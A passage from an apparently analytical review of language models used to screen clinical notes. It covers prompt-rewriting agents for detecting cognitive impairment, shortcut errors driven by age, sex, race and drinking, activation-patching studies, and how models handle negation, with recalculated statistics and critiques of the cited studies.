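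The usual summary score hides the problem even more thoroughly. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number:

F1 = (2 × true positives) / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

This formula does not include patients whom the model correctly clears, so XP3's F1 is the same whether the model cleared those 27 patients or failed to give a usable answer for them. Tian and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.91 for their two workflows on the refinement set, but these scores don't show how many healthy patients the model left undecided.

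XP4 did somewhat better, correctly clearing 29 of the 50. For the other 21, the model either wrongly flagged a concern or gave an uncertain answer. It also cleared 6 patients who did have concerns, so 29 of its 35 negative answers were right. That gives a negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who are free of the condition) of 0.83, but the paper prints 0.93, which is probably a typo. The predictive values printed for AP1, one of the software-written prompts, don't match its counts either, so it is safer to recalculate these results from the patient counts before using them.

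### Software that rewrites the prompt

The team automated prompt rewriting because having experts do it was hard to scale and gave inconsistent results, according to TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*. The researchers later released their software as Pythia, a free tool for improving prompts. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in the most detail in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*.

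Pythia uses five "agents". The word suggests five different programs, but each is the same language model with different instructions. A round of rewriting goes as follows:

1. The specialist agent reads each note with the current prompt and answers yes or no.
2. The program compares the answers with the clinicians' labels and calculates sensitivity and specificity. If both reach the targets set by the user, it stops.
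3. If one falls short, the program works on that one. If both do, it starts with sensitivity.
4. An improver agent looks at each relevant mistake and explains in words what the specialist overlooked. One improver handles false positives and another handles misses.
5. A summariser agent combines the explanations and writes a new prompt. There is again one for each kind of mistake.

The summariser that handles false positives has instructions to tighten loose criteria and add exclusion rules. The loop can therefore reach the same remedy as the experts in the same way, by examining false positives and identifying what the model should have ignored.

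No person edits the prompt, but every round depends on the clinicians' labels, and an improver agent assumes they are correct. If a clinician missed a concern that the model found, the improver will still explain why the model should have answered no, and the summariser may turn that explanation into a rule.

Tian and colleagues' software needed only two rewrites, AP1 and AP2, while the experts had made four. With AP2, the model made no false positives on either set of patients. This is surprising because AP2 lists cognitive tests among the grounds for answering yes, which seems likely to make the model flag anyone who has taken one. It even lists "absence of delirium". Delirium is a sudden state of confusion, usually caused by an acute illness, and almost everyone at a routine appointment is free of it, including the invented woman with the normal Mini-Cog.

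The list probably comes from the definition of mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia. *Usefulness of Orientation to the Year as an Aid to Case Finding* sets out the criteria that the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association revised in 2011. They require a concern about a change in cognition, objective evidence of impairment, preserved independence in daily life and the absence of dementia. A patient has to meet all of them, and *Food Insecurity Is Associated with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a study of older South Africans, applies them that way. When every criterion must be met, requiring the absence of a condition makes sense because it rules out another explanation for the patient's symptoms. AP2 has similar items, but any one of them is enough, so a healthy person would qualify.

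Llama 3 8B evidently did not apply the list literally. Perhaps the clinical vocabulary led it to check whether a patient resembled the whole description, or the longer prompt raised the standard of evidence in some other way. The study does not identify the reason, but it does establish that a prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording. A careful reviewer would have rejected AP2 immediately and might well have approved XP3, with which the model missed 14 of 33 patients.

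This weakens one of the arguments for the method. Tian told TechTarget that the results are "not a black box", because people can follow how the agents refine the prompt. They can, but reading a prompt is of limited use if the model does not follow it. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* similarly measured how often models changed their answers about patient charts when the prompt was reworded, and found that a more accurate prompt was not necessarily more stable.

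### When more rewriting makes things worse

Two rewrites went well in the first study. Cagan and colleagues, from the same research group, then ran the loop for seven rounds on a different task, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They had 400 notes, each from a different patient, half for development and half for validation. They looked for three symptoms: shortness of breath (in 23 percent of the notes), chest pain (12 percent) and the "brain fog" of Long COVID (3 percent). The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom.

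For brain fog, validation sensitivity swung between 100 percent and zero. The loop tightened the prompt to remove false alarms, but went so far that the model detected no cases. It then loosened the prompt to recover the missed cases, went too far again, and the cycle repeated. In the third and sixth rounds, the model missed every patient with brain fog, yet its accuracy was still at least 95 percent because most patients did not have brain fog and it classified them correctly.

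| Symptom | F1 in first round | F1 in seventh round |
|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 |

As a safeguard, Pythia already returned to the previous prompt whenever a rewrite lowered F1 on the development notes. Cagan and colleagues added a sixth agent that redirected the loop when it stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the best development score, an F1 of 0.47, but a validation score of zero, because the resulting prompt worked only for the few brain fog cases in the development notes.

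Letting all seven rounds finish and then picking the prompt with the best development score worked better. The chosen prompt came from the first round every time, so the six further rounds of criticism and rewriting contributed nothing to the final results. Cagan and colleagues present this as a success for the system because it beat a list of expert-chosen keywords on two of the three symptoms. The 331 percent improvement for brain fog is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against a keyword list that flagged every note.

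Exclusion rules correct for false alarms, but a process that keeps adding them can end with a prompt that finds nothing. Each half of the notes had only about six brain fog cases, so the loop had very little evidence to show when the prompt was missing cases.

### The version published in 2026

On 7 January 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a revised version of the Mass General Brigham study. The software now ran on Llama 3.1 8B, with the five agents described above. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), by the group that built the software, stresses that a model of this size can run inside a hospital, so patients' notes never have to leave it. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that the expert workflow used three models.

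| | Software | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| F1, refinement set | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| F1, validation set | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The agents did better than the experts' prompt on the patients used to develop the prompts, but worse on new patients. CLAI's headline that the agents "outperform human prompt engineering" is therefore true only of the first group.

The software's specificity on validation was 98 percent, so the original error had almost disappeared. But its sensitivity fell from 91 percent on the refinement set to 62 percent on validation. The bare question in the 2025 version had missed only 3 of 33 validation patients, although with an earlier model.

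CLAI attributes the drop to a "prevalence shift", as half of the refinement patients had concerns but only a third of the validation patients did. This explanation is doubtful, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients who have the condition. Having fewer of them makes the figure less precise but does not in itself lower it. Something else about the patients or the prompt must also differ. The most likely cause is that the prompt had come to fit the particular 100 patients on whom the software refined it, as happened with brain fog. The experts' prompts in the 2025 version show a similar decline. With XP4, the model missed 12 percent of the patients with concerns in the refinement set and 30 percent in the validation set. If so, adjusting for prevalence, one of the remedies CLAI proposes, will not fix the problem, but refining the prompt on more patients might.

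CLAI also states that when the system flags a concern, "clinicians can trust it". About 94 percent of flags would be right at the study's prevalence of 33 percent, and about 74 percent at the 8.6 percent prevalence found in primary care. Even the lower figure is far better than the result with the bare question.

Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that no one is yet using the system in clinical practice. In the article, Karin Verspoor, an RMIT University researcher who was not involved in the study, cautions that the system may be less accurate at hospitals that write their notes differently.

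### Who was right when the model and the clinicians disagreed

The researchers asked an independent expert to re-examine cases where the software and the original reviewers disagreed. Two figures have circulated for how often the expert sided with the software, 44 percent and 58 percent, and news reports have sometimes treated them as measuring the same thing.

The 44 percent figure covers only misses. HealthDay reports that in 7 of 16 cases scored as false negatives, the expert thought the software's negative answer was correct. Mass General Brigham gives the 58 percent figure for all disagreements, including patients whom only the software flagged. Live Science applies the 44 percent to all disagreements, apparently by mistake.

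The two figures are compatible only if the expert sided with the software much more often when it flagged a concern than when it did not. Getting from 7 of 16 to 58 percent overall takes at least eight more disagreements, with the expert supporting the software in seven of them. The validation set can't have supplied these, because at 98 percent specificity the software would have wrongly flagged only one or two of the set's 67 patients without concerns. The 58 percent must therefore include cases from elsewhere in the study, but Mass General Brigham does not say how many.

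It is unclear whether the 16 cases came from one set of patients or both. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes nearly on par with humans* puts them in the validation set. But if that set still had 33 patients with concerns, a sensitivity of 62 percent would mean 12 or 13 misses. Adding the 4 or 5 misses expected from the refinement set gives 16 to 18, so the 16 may include cases from both sets.

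If all 16 belong to the validation set, accepting the expert's verdict would raise the sensitivity from 62 to about 74 percent. But Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, call this kind of re-checking "discrepancy analysis" and advise against it because it gives biased estimates. When an expert reviews only the disagreements, every change of verdict favours the software, and cases in which the software and the reviewers made the same mistake are never checked. A fairer check would include a sample of the cases on which they agreed. According to Live Science, the expert did not know which verdict had come from the software, which prevents favouritism but does not remove the bias from reviewing only disagreements.

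The re-reading is more informative about what the software was doing. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software had only the clinical notes, while the original reviewers had the complete medical record. In some of its misses, the software may therefore have read the notes correctly, because the patient's impairment was documented elsewhere. These cases still count as misses if the hospital wants to find impaired patients.

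Given only the bare question, the earlier model had treated almost anything as a sign of decline, but the refined system was sometimes too strict. Mass General Brigham reports that it tended to miss cognitive concerns that appeared only in a problem list, the running list of a patient's diagnoses. Hossein Estiri, one of the study's senior researchers, told Live Science that it often did not flag patients whose notes did not directly describe memory problems or confusion, even if a diagnosis of cognitive decline was listed elsewhere in the record. Estiri regards this as a more conservative use of clinical definitions. These misses are harder to excuse than the others, though, because a listed diagnosis is a clinician's recorded judgement that the patient is impaired, which is far stronger evidence than age or high blood pressure.

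## Related conditions and demographics taken for findings

One likely cause of the false alarms that followed the bare question at Mass General Brigham is the text that models learn from. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and pages about dementia often mention old age, high blood pressure and family history. Training on these pages makes the model more likely to predict dementia as a topic when a text mentions old age. This association helps the model write about medicine, but when it has to answer "yes" or "no" after the invented note, the words "78-year-old", "hypertension" and "Mother had dementia" can all make "yes" more probable, although nobody has observed a symptom.

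Computer scientists call a feature a shortcut when it often accompanies the right answer and a model uses it in place of the evidence. Most people with dementia are old, so a model that says every old patient has dementia will find most of the cases, but it will also wrongly diagnose the old patients who don't have it.

### How far word counts can go

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how well a program can diagnose from co-occurrence alone, meaning how often two terms appear near each other in text. They used 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o first extracted five short phrases from each question, such as "drooping eyelid" and "double vision". The program then searched a language model's training text for each diagnosis. It counted how often the diagnosis occurred at all, and how often it occurred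 within about 1,000 word-pieces of each phrase. It chose the diagnosis with the highest score:

score(d) = C(d) × [C(d, x₁) / C(d)] × [C(d, x₂) / C(d)] × … × [C(d, x₅) / C(d)]

Here C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d occurs, and C(d, x) is the number of times it occurs near phrase x. The formula is Bayes' theorem with word counts in place of patient counts, and it treats the five phrases as independent of one another.

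Because the counts are of words rather than patients, C(d) measures how much people write about a disease, which can differ greatly from how many people have it, and C(d, x) rises whether x is a symptom of the disease or a risk factor for it. For example, a web page saying that hypertension raises the risk of dementia increases C(dementia, hypertension), just as a page about memory loss in dementia increases C(dementia, memory loss).

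| Text that the program searched | Word counts, correct answers | Language model, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, the training text of OLMo | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B Instruct) |
| RedPajama, a reconstruction of LLaMA's training text | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

Guessing would give 20 percent. Word counts therefore contain enough information to match the exam scores of these two models, from 2024 and 2023.

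The models could have matched the word-counting program's score by a different method. If OLMo had relied on the same counts as the program, the two should have answered mostly the same questions correctly. Both were right on 24.8 percent of the questions, compared with the 20.6 percent that Jia and colleagues would expect if OLMo's correct answers were unrelated to the program's. OLMo correctly answered 53 percent of the questions that the program got right and 36 percent of those it got wrong. This link is modest, and some of it may exist only because certain questions are easier by any method.

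The exam questions also suit counting better than hospital notes do, because they contain fewer denied findings. Only 16 of the 719 questions contained a phrase that GPT-4o had marked as negated, and the program left those phrases out of the score. Denied findings, such as the one in the invented note, would distort the score if a program counted them.

### Drinkers mistaken for drug users

Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed the suspected shortcut from real notes. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used notes from MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records. They studied the social history, the section that covers topics such as work, housing, smoking and drinking. A model had to find any mention of drug use and classify the use as current, past or absent. People who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs, just as older people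 are more likely to have dementia, but drinking is not a sign of drug use. If a note says that a patient drinks occasionally and denies taking drugs, the model should answer "none".

Llama 3.1 70B was first given instructions without examples. Among patients with no documented drug use, it wrongly reported drug use in 66.21 percent of notes that recorded past or present drinking and 28.83 percent of notes that did not. When the notes were divided by smoking instead, the rates were 61.11 and 29.76 percent.

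These groups overlap, because some non-drinkers smoke and some non-smokers drink. Sakib and colleagues report only percentages, but these correspond to 367 notes, and we can use them to derive four separate groups.

| What the note records | Notes without drug use | Wrongly labelled as drug use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drinking nor smoking | 146 | 28 (19%) |
| Smoking only | 76 | 36 (47%) |
| Drinking only | 59 | 33 (56%) |
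| Both | 86 | 63 (73%) |

Either habit alone more than doubles the error rate, and both together nearly quadruple it. The 19 percent error rate in the top row needs a different explanation, since those patients neither drank nor smoked as far as the notes showed. The model may have misread denials or invented drug use.

The difference between groups could have come from other differences in drinkers' notes, so the researchers tested whether the mentions of alcohol caused the wrong answers by deleting them and running the model again. The false positive rate in the drinkers' notes fell from 66.21 to 55.17 percent, so some of the wrong answers did depend on the mentions of alcohol.

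But most of the 37-point gap between drinkers' notes and the others must have another source. The fall of 11 points is less than a third of that gap, and the gap narrowed only to 30 points because the rate in the other notes also fell, from 28.83 to 25.23 percent. Many of those other notes probably mention alcohol to say that the patient doesn't drink.

Smoking may explain some of the drug use the model reported after mentions of alcohol were deleted, because the researchers deleted mentions of alcohol and of smoking in separate runs. It can't explain all of it. Among patients who drank but did not smoke, the model still reported drug use in 24 of 59 notes (41 percent) after the deletion, compared with 23 of 146 (16 percent) among patients who did neither. Something else in the drinkers' notes was leading the model to report drug use. It could be leftover phrases about amounts or about when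 the patient quit, other facts about a troubled life, or vaguer statements about drugs. The experiment does not distinguish between these.

Other models behaved differently, even with three worked examples in the prompt. Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama tuned on medical text, had a false positive rate of 66.90 percent in drinkers' notes and 16.22 percent in the others, so medical training had not removed the association. Qwen-72B made mistakes about as often in smokers' notes (53.09 percent) as in non-smokers' notes (53.17 percent). Smoking therefore did not explain its errors, which shows that a high false positive rate alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

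The researchers also conclude that the models used the patient's sex. In drinkers' notes, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use for 74 of 104 men (71.15 percent) and 22 of 41 women (53.66 percent), while in the other notes the rates were almost equal. This evidence is weaker, partly because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. The researchers also took each patient's sex from the hospital database and compared different patients, instead of changing the sex in the same note, so the men's notes may have described heavier drinking. In drinkers' notes, Qwen-72B made the error more often for women (68.29 percent) than for men (60.58 percent).

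### Examples, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Sakib and colleagues tried several remedies. They added three worked examples to the prompt, then up to eight. They warned the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another, and told it to extract only what is stated in the note and to answer "none" if the note does not mention drugs. They asked the model to identify the relevant information and explain its reasoning before answering. They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training it further on labelled notes of the same kind.

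| Model and method | False positives, drinkers' notes | False positives, other notes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 66.21% | 28.83% | 37 |
| With three examples | 48.28% | 11.71% | 37 |
| With up to eight examples | 45.52% | 10.81% | 35 |
| With the warning | 40.69% | 5.41% | 35 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 33.79% | 6.76% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.10% | 37.39% | 36 |
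| After fine-tuning | 32.41% | 12.16% | 20 |

Every method reduced the false positives, but most of them hardly changed the gap between drinkers' notes and the others. The warning is the most surprising case, because it described the exact inference the model was making. If it had stopped the model from inferring drug use from drinking, the false-positive rate should have fallen much more in drinkers' notes than in the others, but it fell by 26 points in drinkers' notes and 23 in the others. The warning seems to have made the model need more evidence in general, as the longer prompts at Mass General Brigham may also have done. The association became stronger in relative terms, with false positives 2.3 times as common in drinkers' notes as in the others before the warning and 7.5 times as common after it.

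Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, but by less than the fall from 66.21 to 33.79 percent suggests, because that prompt also contained the three examples. Adding reasoning to the examples removed a further 14 points. Results for the other large models varied. In drinkers' notes, reasoning brought Qwen-72B down from 62.76 to 28.97 percent, but Llama3-Med42-70B only from 66.90 to 48.28 percent. The warning barely affected Llama3-Med42-70B, which was still at 62.76 percent.

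Fine-tuning narrowed the gap most. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on drinkers' notes as the 70-billion-parameter model with reasoning. However, the training and test notes came from the same collection, so the smaller model might do less well at a hospital where clinicians write differently.

All these figures are seriously limited because the researchers measured only false positives. A model that always answered "none" would have no false positives. The XP3 prompt at Mass General Brigham reduced false alarms but led the model to miss many patients, and these results don't rule out a similar problem. Without the sensitivity of each method, nobody can say which one a hospital should prefer.

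### When age, sex or race should count

Age, sex and race are more difficult than a recorded behaviour such as drinking, because they appear in almost every note and many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. A model can legitimately use such a difference as a prior when the user wants a probability and the model weights it accurately.

A model uses age in place of evidence when it reports age as something a clinician observed. Suppose someone changes only the patient's age in an invented note, from 78 to 48. If the model's answer to "has anyone recorded a cognitive concern?" changes from yes to no, the model was counting age as a finding.

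No general list can therefore sort demographic facts into allowed and forbidden ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *MedQA-MM* about exam questions that include medical images. A patient's age or sex can be necessary for answering one question but make it possible to answer another without looking at the image, so each question must be judged separately. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by using cases that clinicians wrote so that the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis. If a model's answer changes with the patient's sex in these cases, the change cannot be justified by a difference in prevalence.

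Even when a difference is real, a model can exaggerate it. In the best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe typical patients with various diseases. Women made up 97 percent of the invented patients with rheumatoid arthritis, compared with about 66 percent of real ones, according to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The ratio of women to men was therefore about 32 to 1 instead of about 2 to 1, and a model that diagnosed people at that ratio would overlook the disease in many men.

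But writing an example is a different task from making a diagnosis. Someone asked to describe one typical patient with rheumatoid arthritis will reasonably choose a woman every time. The 97 percent may partly reflect this preference for the typical case rather than an estimate of how many patients are women.

It can also be unclear what a model's answers should be compared with. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) had GPT-4o assign sentences about symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to "women", "men" or, as a check for meaningless answers, "basketball". They compared the answers with the proportions of women and men in a clinical sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD, which is better than assuming that an unbiased model would split the sentences equally between women and men. But the sample contains only people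 who already had a diagnosis. If doctors have been overlooking ADHD in women, as Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan point out, the proportions in such samples reflect those mistakes.

Their results also depended on how the prompt indicated sex. When the prompt used the words "women" and "men", GPT-4o generally leaned towards women more than the clinical proportions would justify. When it used first names such as Kristin and Shawn, the answers were closer to those proportions or to an even split. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training against bias may over-correct when a prompt names a group openly. Because results can differ by cue, an audit that uses only one kind can give a misleading picture of a model.

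### Probes that supply only demographics

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of demographics alone. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a patient's race, ethnicity or sex, with no clinical information, and asked about the risk of type 2 diabetes. In the United States, diagnosed diabetes is most common among Black adults and least common among white adults, and men have a higher risk than women.

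The model sometimes followed these patterns and sometimes contradicted them, as well as itself. In one answer it cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that white people have the highest rates, and in another it gave the correct order. It wrote both that "women are at lower risk than men" and that "men are generally at lower risk than women". The researchers had set the model to produce its most probable text, so the contradictions must have come from differences between the prompts, not random variation. Because the model's prior reverses from one prompt to another, it isn't useful even for estimating a probability.

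The same researchers had seen predictions from patients' notes improve when the models also received demographic details, but they warn that the gain may come from unstable shortcuts. Their test set supports this concern because they had matched the patients with and without diabetes on age, sex and race, so group differences alone should have been of little use in predicting who was ill. The details might still have helped the models interpret clinical facts in the notes. Adding the details increased the imbalance between the sexes in one hospital's data and reduced it in the other's.

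Larger and newer models also produce diagnoses from demographics alone. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, then asked them to describe it and give a final diagnosis in a fixed format. The prompts gave the patient's age, sex and race in twelve combinations, and Vohra ran each combination 100 times for a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a skin mole. The right response was always to report that the image was missing.

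| Model | Combinations in which it named a disease at least once | Most striking result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 36 | Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of answers about a chest X-ray for 32-year-old Black men, and the same share for women |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 36 | Melanoma in 94% of answers about a mole for 65-year-old white men |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Few, and rarely | Sarcoidosis in 3% of answers about a chest X-ray for 32-year-old Black women |

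Claude Opus 4.7 never named a skin disease without a description of the patient. When the words "65-year-old white man" were added, it diagnosed cancer where it had previously refused to answer. In one answer about a chest X-ray, the model listed "demographics" as a reason to suspect sarcoidosis.

Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the direction of these shifts could reflect either bias or accurate knowledge of prevalence. The size of the shifts is harder to defend, because most moles on 65-year-old white men are harmless and most young Black adults who have a chest X-ray do not have sarcoidosis. A model that used prevalence correctly and had to name the most likely diagnosis would not choose melanoma 94 times in 100. The tested model seems to have chosen the disease most strongly associated with the description, which is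 the same mistake as answering yes because a patient is 78.

When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, while GPT-5.4 kept naming diseases at about the same rate. An audit that used "lesion" would have missed this problem in Claude. The false claim of an attachment and the required diagnosis field also encouraged an answer, so these rates do not predict how often the models would diagnose from demographics in ordinary use.

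In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named melanoma. A person who read the explanation would probably discount the diagnosis, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record a suspected cancer.

Models can also add demographics that the prompt doesn't mention. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) measured how often 47 models mentioned an unstated characteristic of patients when they answered medical questions. They normally did so in 0.7 percent of answers, but the rate rose to 33.1 percent when the prompt included an instruction about diversity, intended to make the model fairer. Most of these additions were harmless general remarks. In 2.4 percent of the answers given under the instruction, the addition changed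 the model's choice, almost always to a wrong one.

### Sex and race inside the model

The probes examine only a model's inputs and outputs. If the model is open, researchers can also look for the information about the patient inside it and change that information.

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Ahsan and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct. When they asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94 percent of the time, though only about 76 percent of real patients are women. They then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations for "Male" from a middle layer into the run about multiple sclerosis. The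 copied activations had no useful effect at their original strength, but when the researchers doubled them, every patient the model described was a man. In the example they print, most other details stayed the same.

A variation on this experiment supports the co-occurrence explanation. Instead of the activations for the word "Male", the researchers used those for "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer. These also made the model describe the patients as men. Outside medicine, they stopped the model from writing "she" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers. The model's internal representation of a disease evidently includes the sex of the patients who have it. Prostate cancer is an extreme case, since only people with a prostate can get it, but the model had also stored a typical patient for multiple sclerosis.

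Race was harder to locate than sex. Both early and middle layers affected it, and changing several neighbouring layers at once worked better than changing one. Even then, the researchers could not switch a patient's race as reliably as sex.

They then tested whether these representations affect a clinical answer. They gave the model summaries of 1,000 hospital stays of women with anxiety, none of which contained the word "depression", and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. To test the effect of sex, they replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient", then patched in activations for one sex or the other. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activations than with the male ones. In a similar test of race, it answered yes 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients, although this difference varied widely across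 four wordings of the question. The clinical facts were identical in each comparison, so the patched information caused the change.

This differs slightly from the error in the invented note because the question was about risk. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, so some difference in the model's answers may be legitimate. The experiment shows that information about sex and race inside a model can change its yes-or-no answer about a patient. However, it used one small model, and doubling the activations may have given them more influence than they normally have.

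Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three small open models for individual neurons, the smallest units of the network, whose output pointed towards words for a racial or ethnic group. Some neurons were associated with explicit labels such as "Asian" and others with countries, languages or surnames, and the pattern differed from model to model. These findings give reason to doubt that information about race and ethnicity is stored in a few places, where engineers might be able to switch it off for tasks such as chart review.

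Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer a patient's race from sentences in hospital notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The most common language recorded for white patients in these notes was Russian. Reversing the neurons associated with the explicit label "Asian" corrected about 80 percent of these mistakes. Reversing the neurons associated with indirect cues, such as the names of Asian countries, worked less well even though those neurons had been more active, so strong activity in a neuron was a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

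The researchers report these corrections for patients whom the models had misclassified. The results do not show whether the same change would have made correct answers wrong for patients who were Asian. The researchers also did not test diagnosis. Neither team tried to locate the patient's age, which would be the most useful thing to find for stopping false alarms about dementia.

### Adding and removing cues in newer models

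Experiments that edit the input text work with any model, open or closed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 302 exam questions that mentioned a patient's background, such as ethnicity, occupation, housing or substance use, but whose answers did not depend on it. They removed the detail or made it neutral, ran each version ten times on 17 model configurations, and compared the answers.

On average, the change made little difference. The three GPT-5.4 models lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy and six Qwen3.5 models lost 1.29. But an average can hide changes in both directions. GPT-5.4, for example, became less accurate while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini improved. In 15.2 percent of the GPT-5.4 runs in which the explanation relied on the background detail, the model was right with the detail and wrong without it. The same thing happened in 69 of 372 recorded uses of details about race, ethnicity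 or origin. These figures are only a rough measure, because some answers would have changed on a simple repeat and GPT-5.4 itself judged the explanations.

In those cases the shortcut had led to the right answer, so exam scores alone would never reveal it. Adding a detail to a case can expose the shortcut by making it lead to a wrong answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a statement about the patient's ethnicity moved GPT-5.4-mini from the correct diagnosis to a wrong one associated with that group. In another, an added remark about poverty or poor access to care, which is at most a risk factor, shifted the answer to tuberculosis. Because these are single cases chosen as illustrations, they show that the error still occurs in models from 2026 but not how often. Measuring its frequency takes a systematic audit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports one that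 adds six demographic descriptions to each of 150 exam questions.

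## How models read denied, normal and missing findings

The wording of the notes probably also contributes to the false alarms, because even a denial or a normal result contains the vocabulary of the disease. A model can misjudge a note in three ways. It may miss the negation and treat "denies memory problems" as "memory problems". It may read the denial correctly but still count the mention as a reason for concern. Or it may treat a finding that the note never mentions as present or absent. Better handling of negation would fix only the first failure, because the second is an error in weighting and the third involves no negation.

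### What "not" changes inside a model

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested how well models handle negation in general. They inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions about facts, logic and images. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid answers correctly. For the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, they checked whether it gave the same answer again.

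The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of these cases. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the lowest. Two commercial models from 2026 were in between, GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40 percent. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and they did especially badly when one of those was the answer they had to avoid.

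To find out why, Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They used activation patching to examine attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. In the early layers, "not" changes the activations at the words that define the kind of answer, here "the capital of".
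2. In the middle layers, the change reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It is similar for all sorts of questions. Subtracting the average change at this position brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.
3. Some attention heads then take less information from "Spain", which weakens the support for "Madrid". Others take more from "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
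4. Certain neurons raise the score of a favoured city, such as Paris.

The model never reliably uses "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. It lowers one answer and raises another, so it can still give the first answer if that answer had strong support to begin with. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it failed. The correction was therefore present in the failed cases but too weak. Doubling the change in the relevant neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in 41 percent of those cases.

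Their training remedy strengthens this correction in proportion to the model's confidence. For each possible next piece of text, a model computes a score. The training target extends the change that "not" already makes to these scores:

target score = original score + β × (score with "not" − original score)

The multiplier β is the smallest value, no lower than 1, that puts another answer ahead by a set fraction of the original lead. In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7.5. Madrid's lead shrinks from 4 to 0.5, but the model still answers "Madrid". If the required margin is half the original lead, Paris must lead by 2 points, which requires a β of about 1.7. The target scores are then about 6.6 for Madrid and 8.6 for Paris.

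The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one set of factual questions. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 percent on new questions from that set and from 47 to 85 percent on the other five sets. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, just as many answers changed under negation, but the model learned to repeat the same few replies.

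These results only partly apply to hospital notes. In the experiment, the negation was in the question, and the model had to come up with a different answer. In chart review, the negation is in the note, so a model asked whether the patient reports memory problems only has to repeat what the clinician wrote. A model may also treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake because the question is odd, whereas "denies memory problems" is a standard phrase in hospital notes.

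The mechanism is more likely to carry over to clinical notes than the error rates are. If a denial in a note also works by weakening a conclusion that other words support, models should misread it most often when those words support the conclusion most strongly. They would then be more likely to misread "denies memory problems" in a note about a 78-year-old whose mother had dementia than in one about a 30-year-old with a sprained ankle. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, and no one has yet tested their training remedy on clinical text.

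### Assertion status in hospital notes

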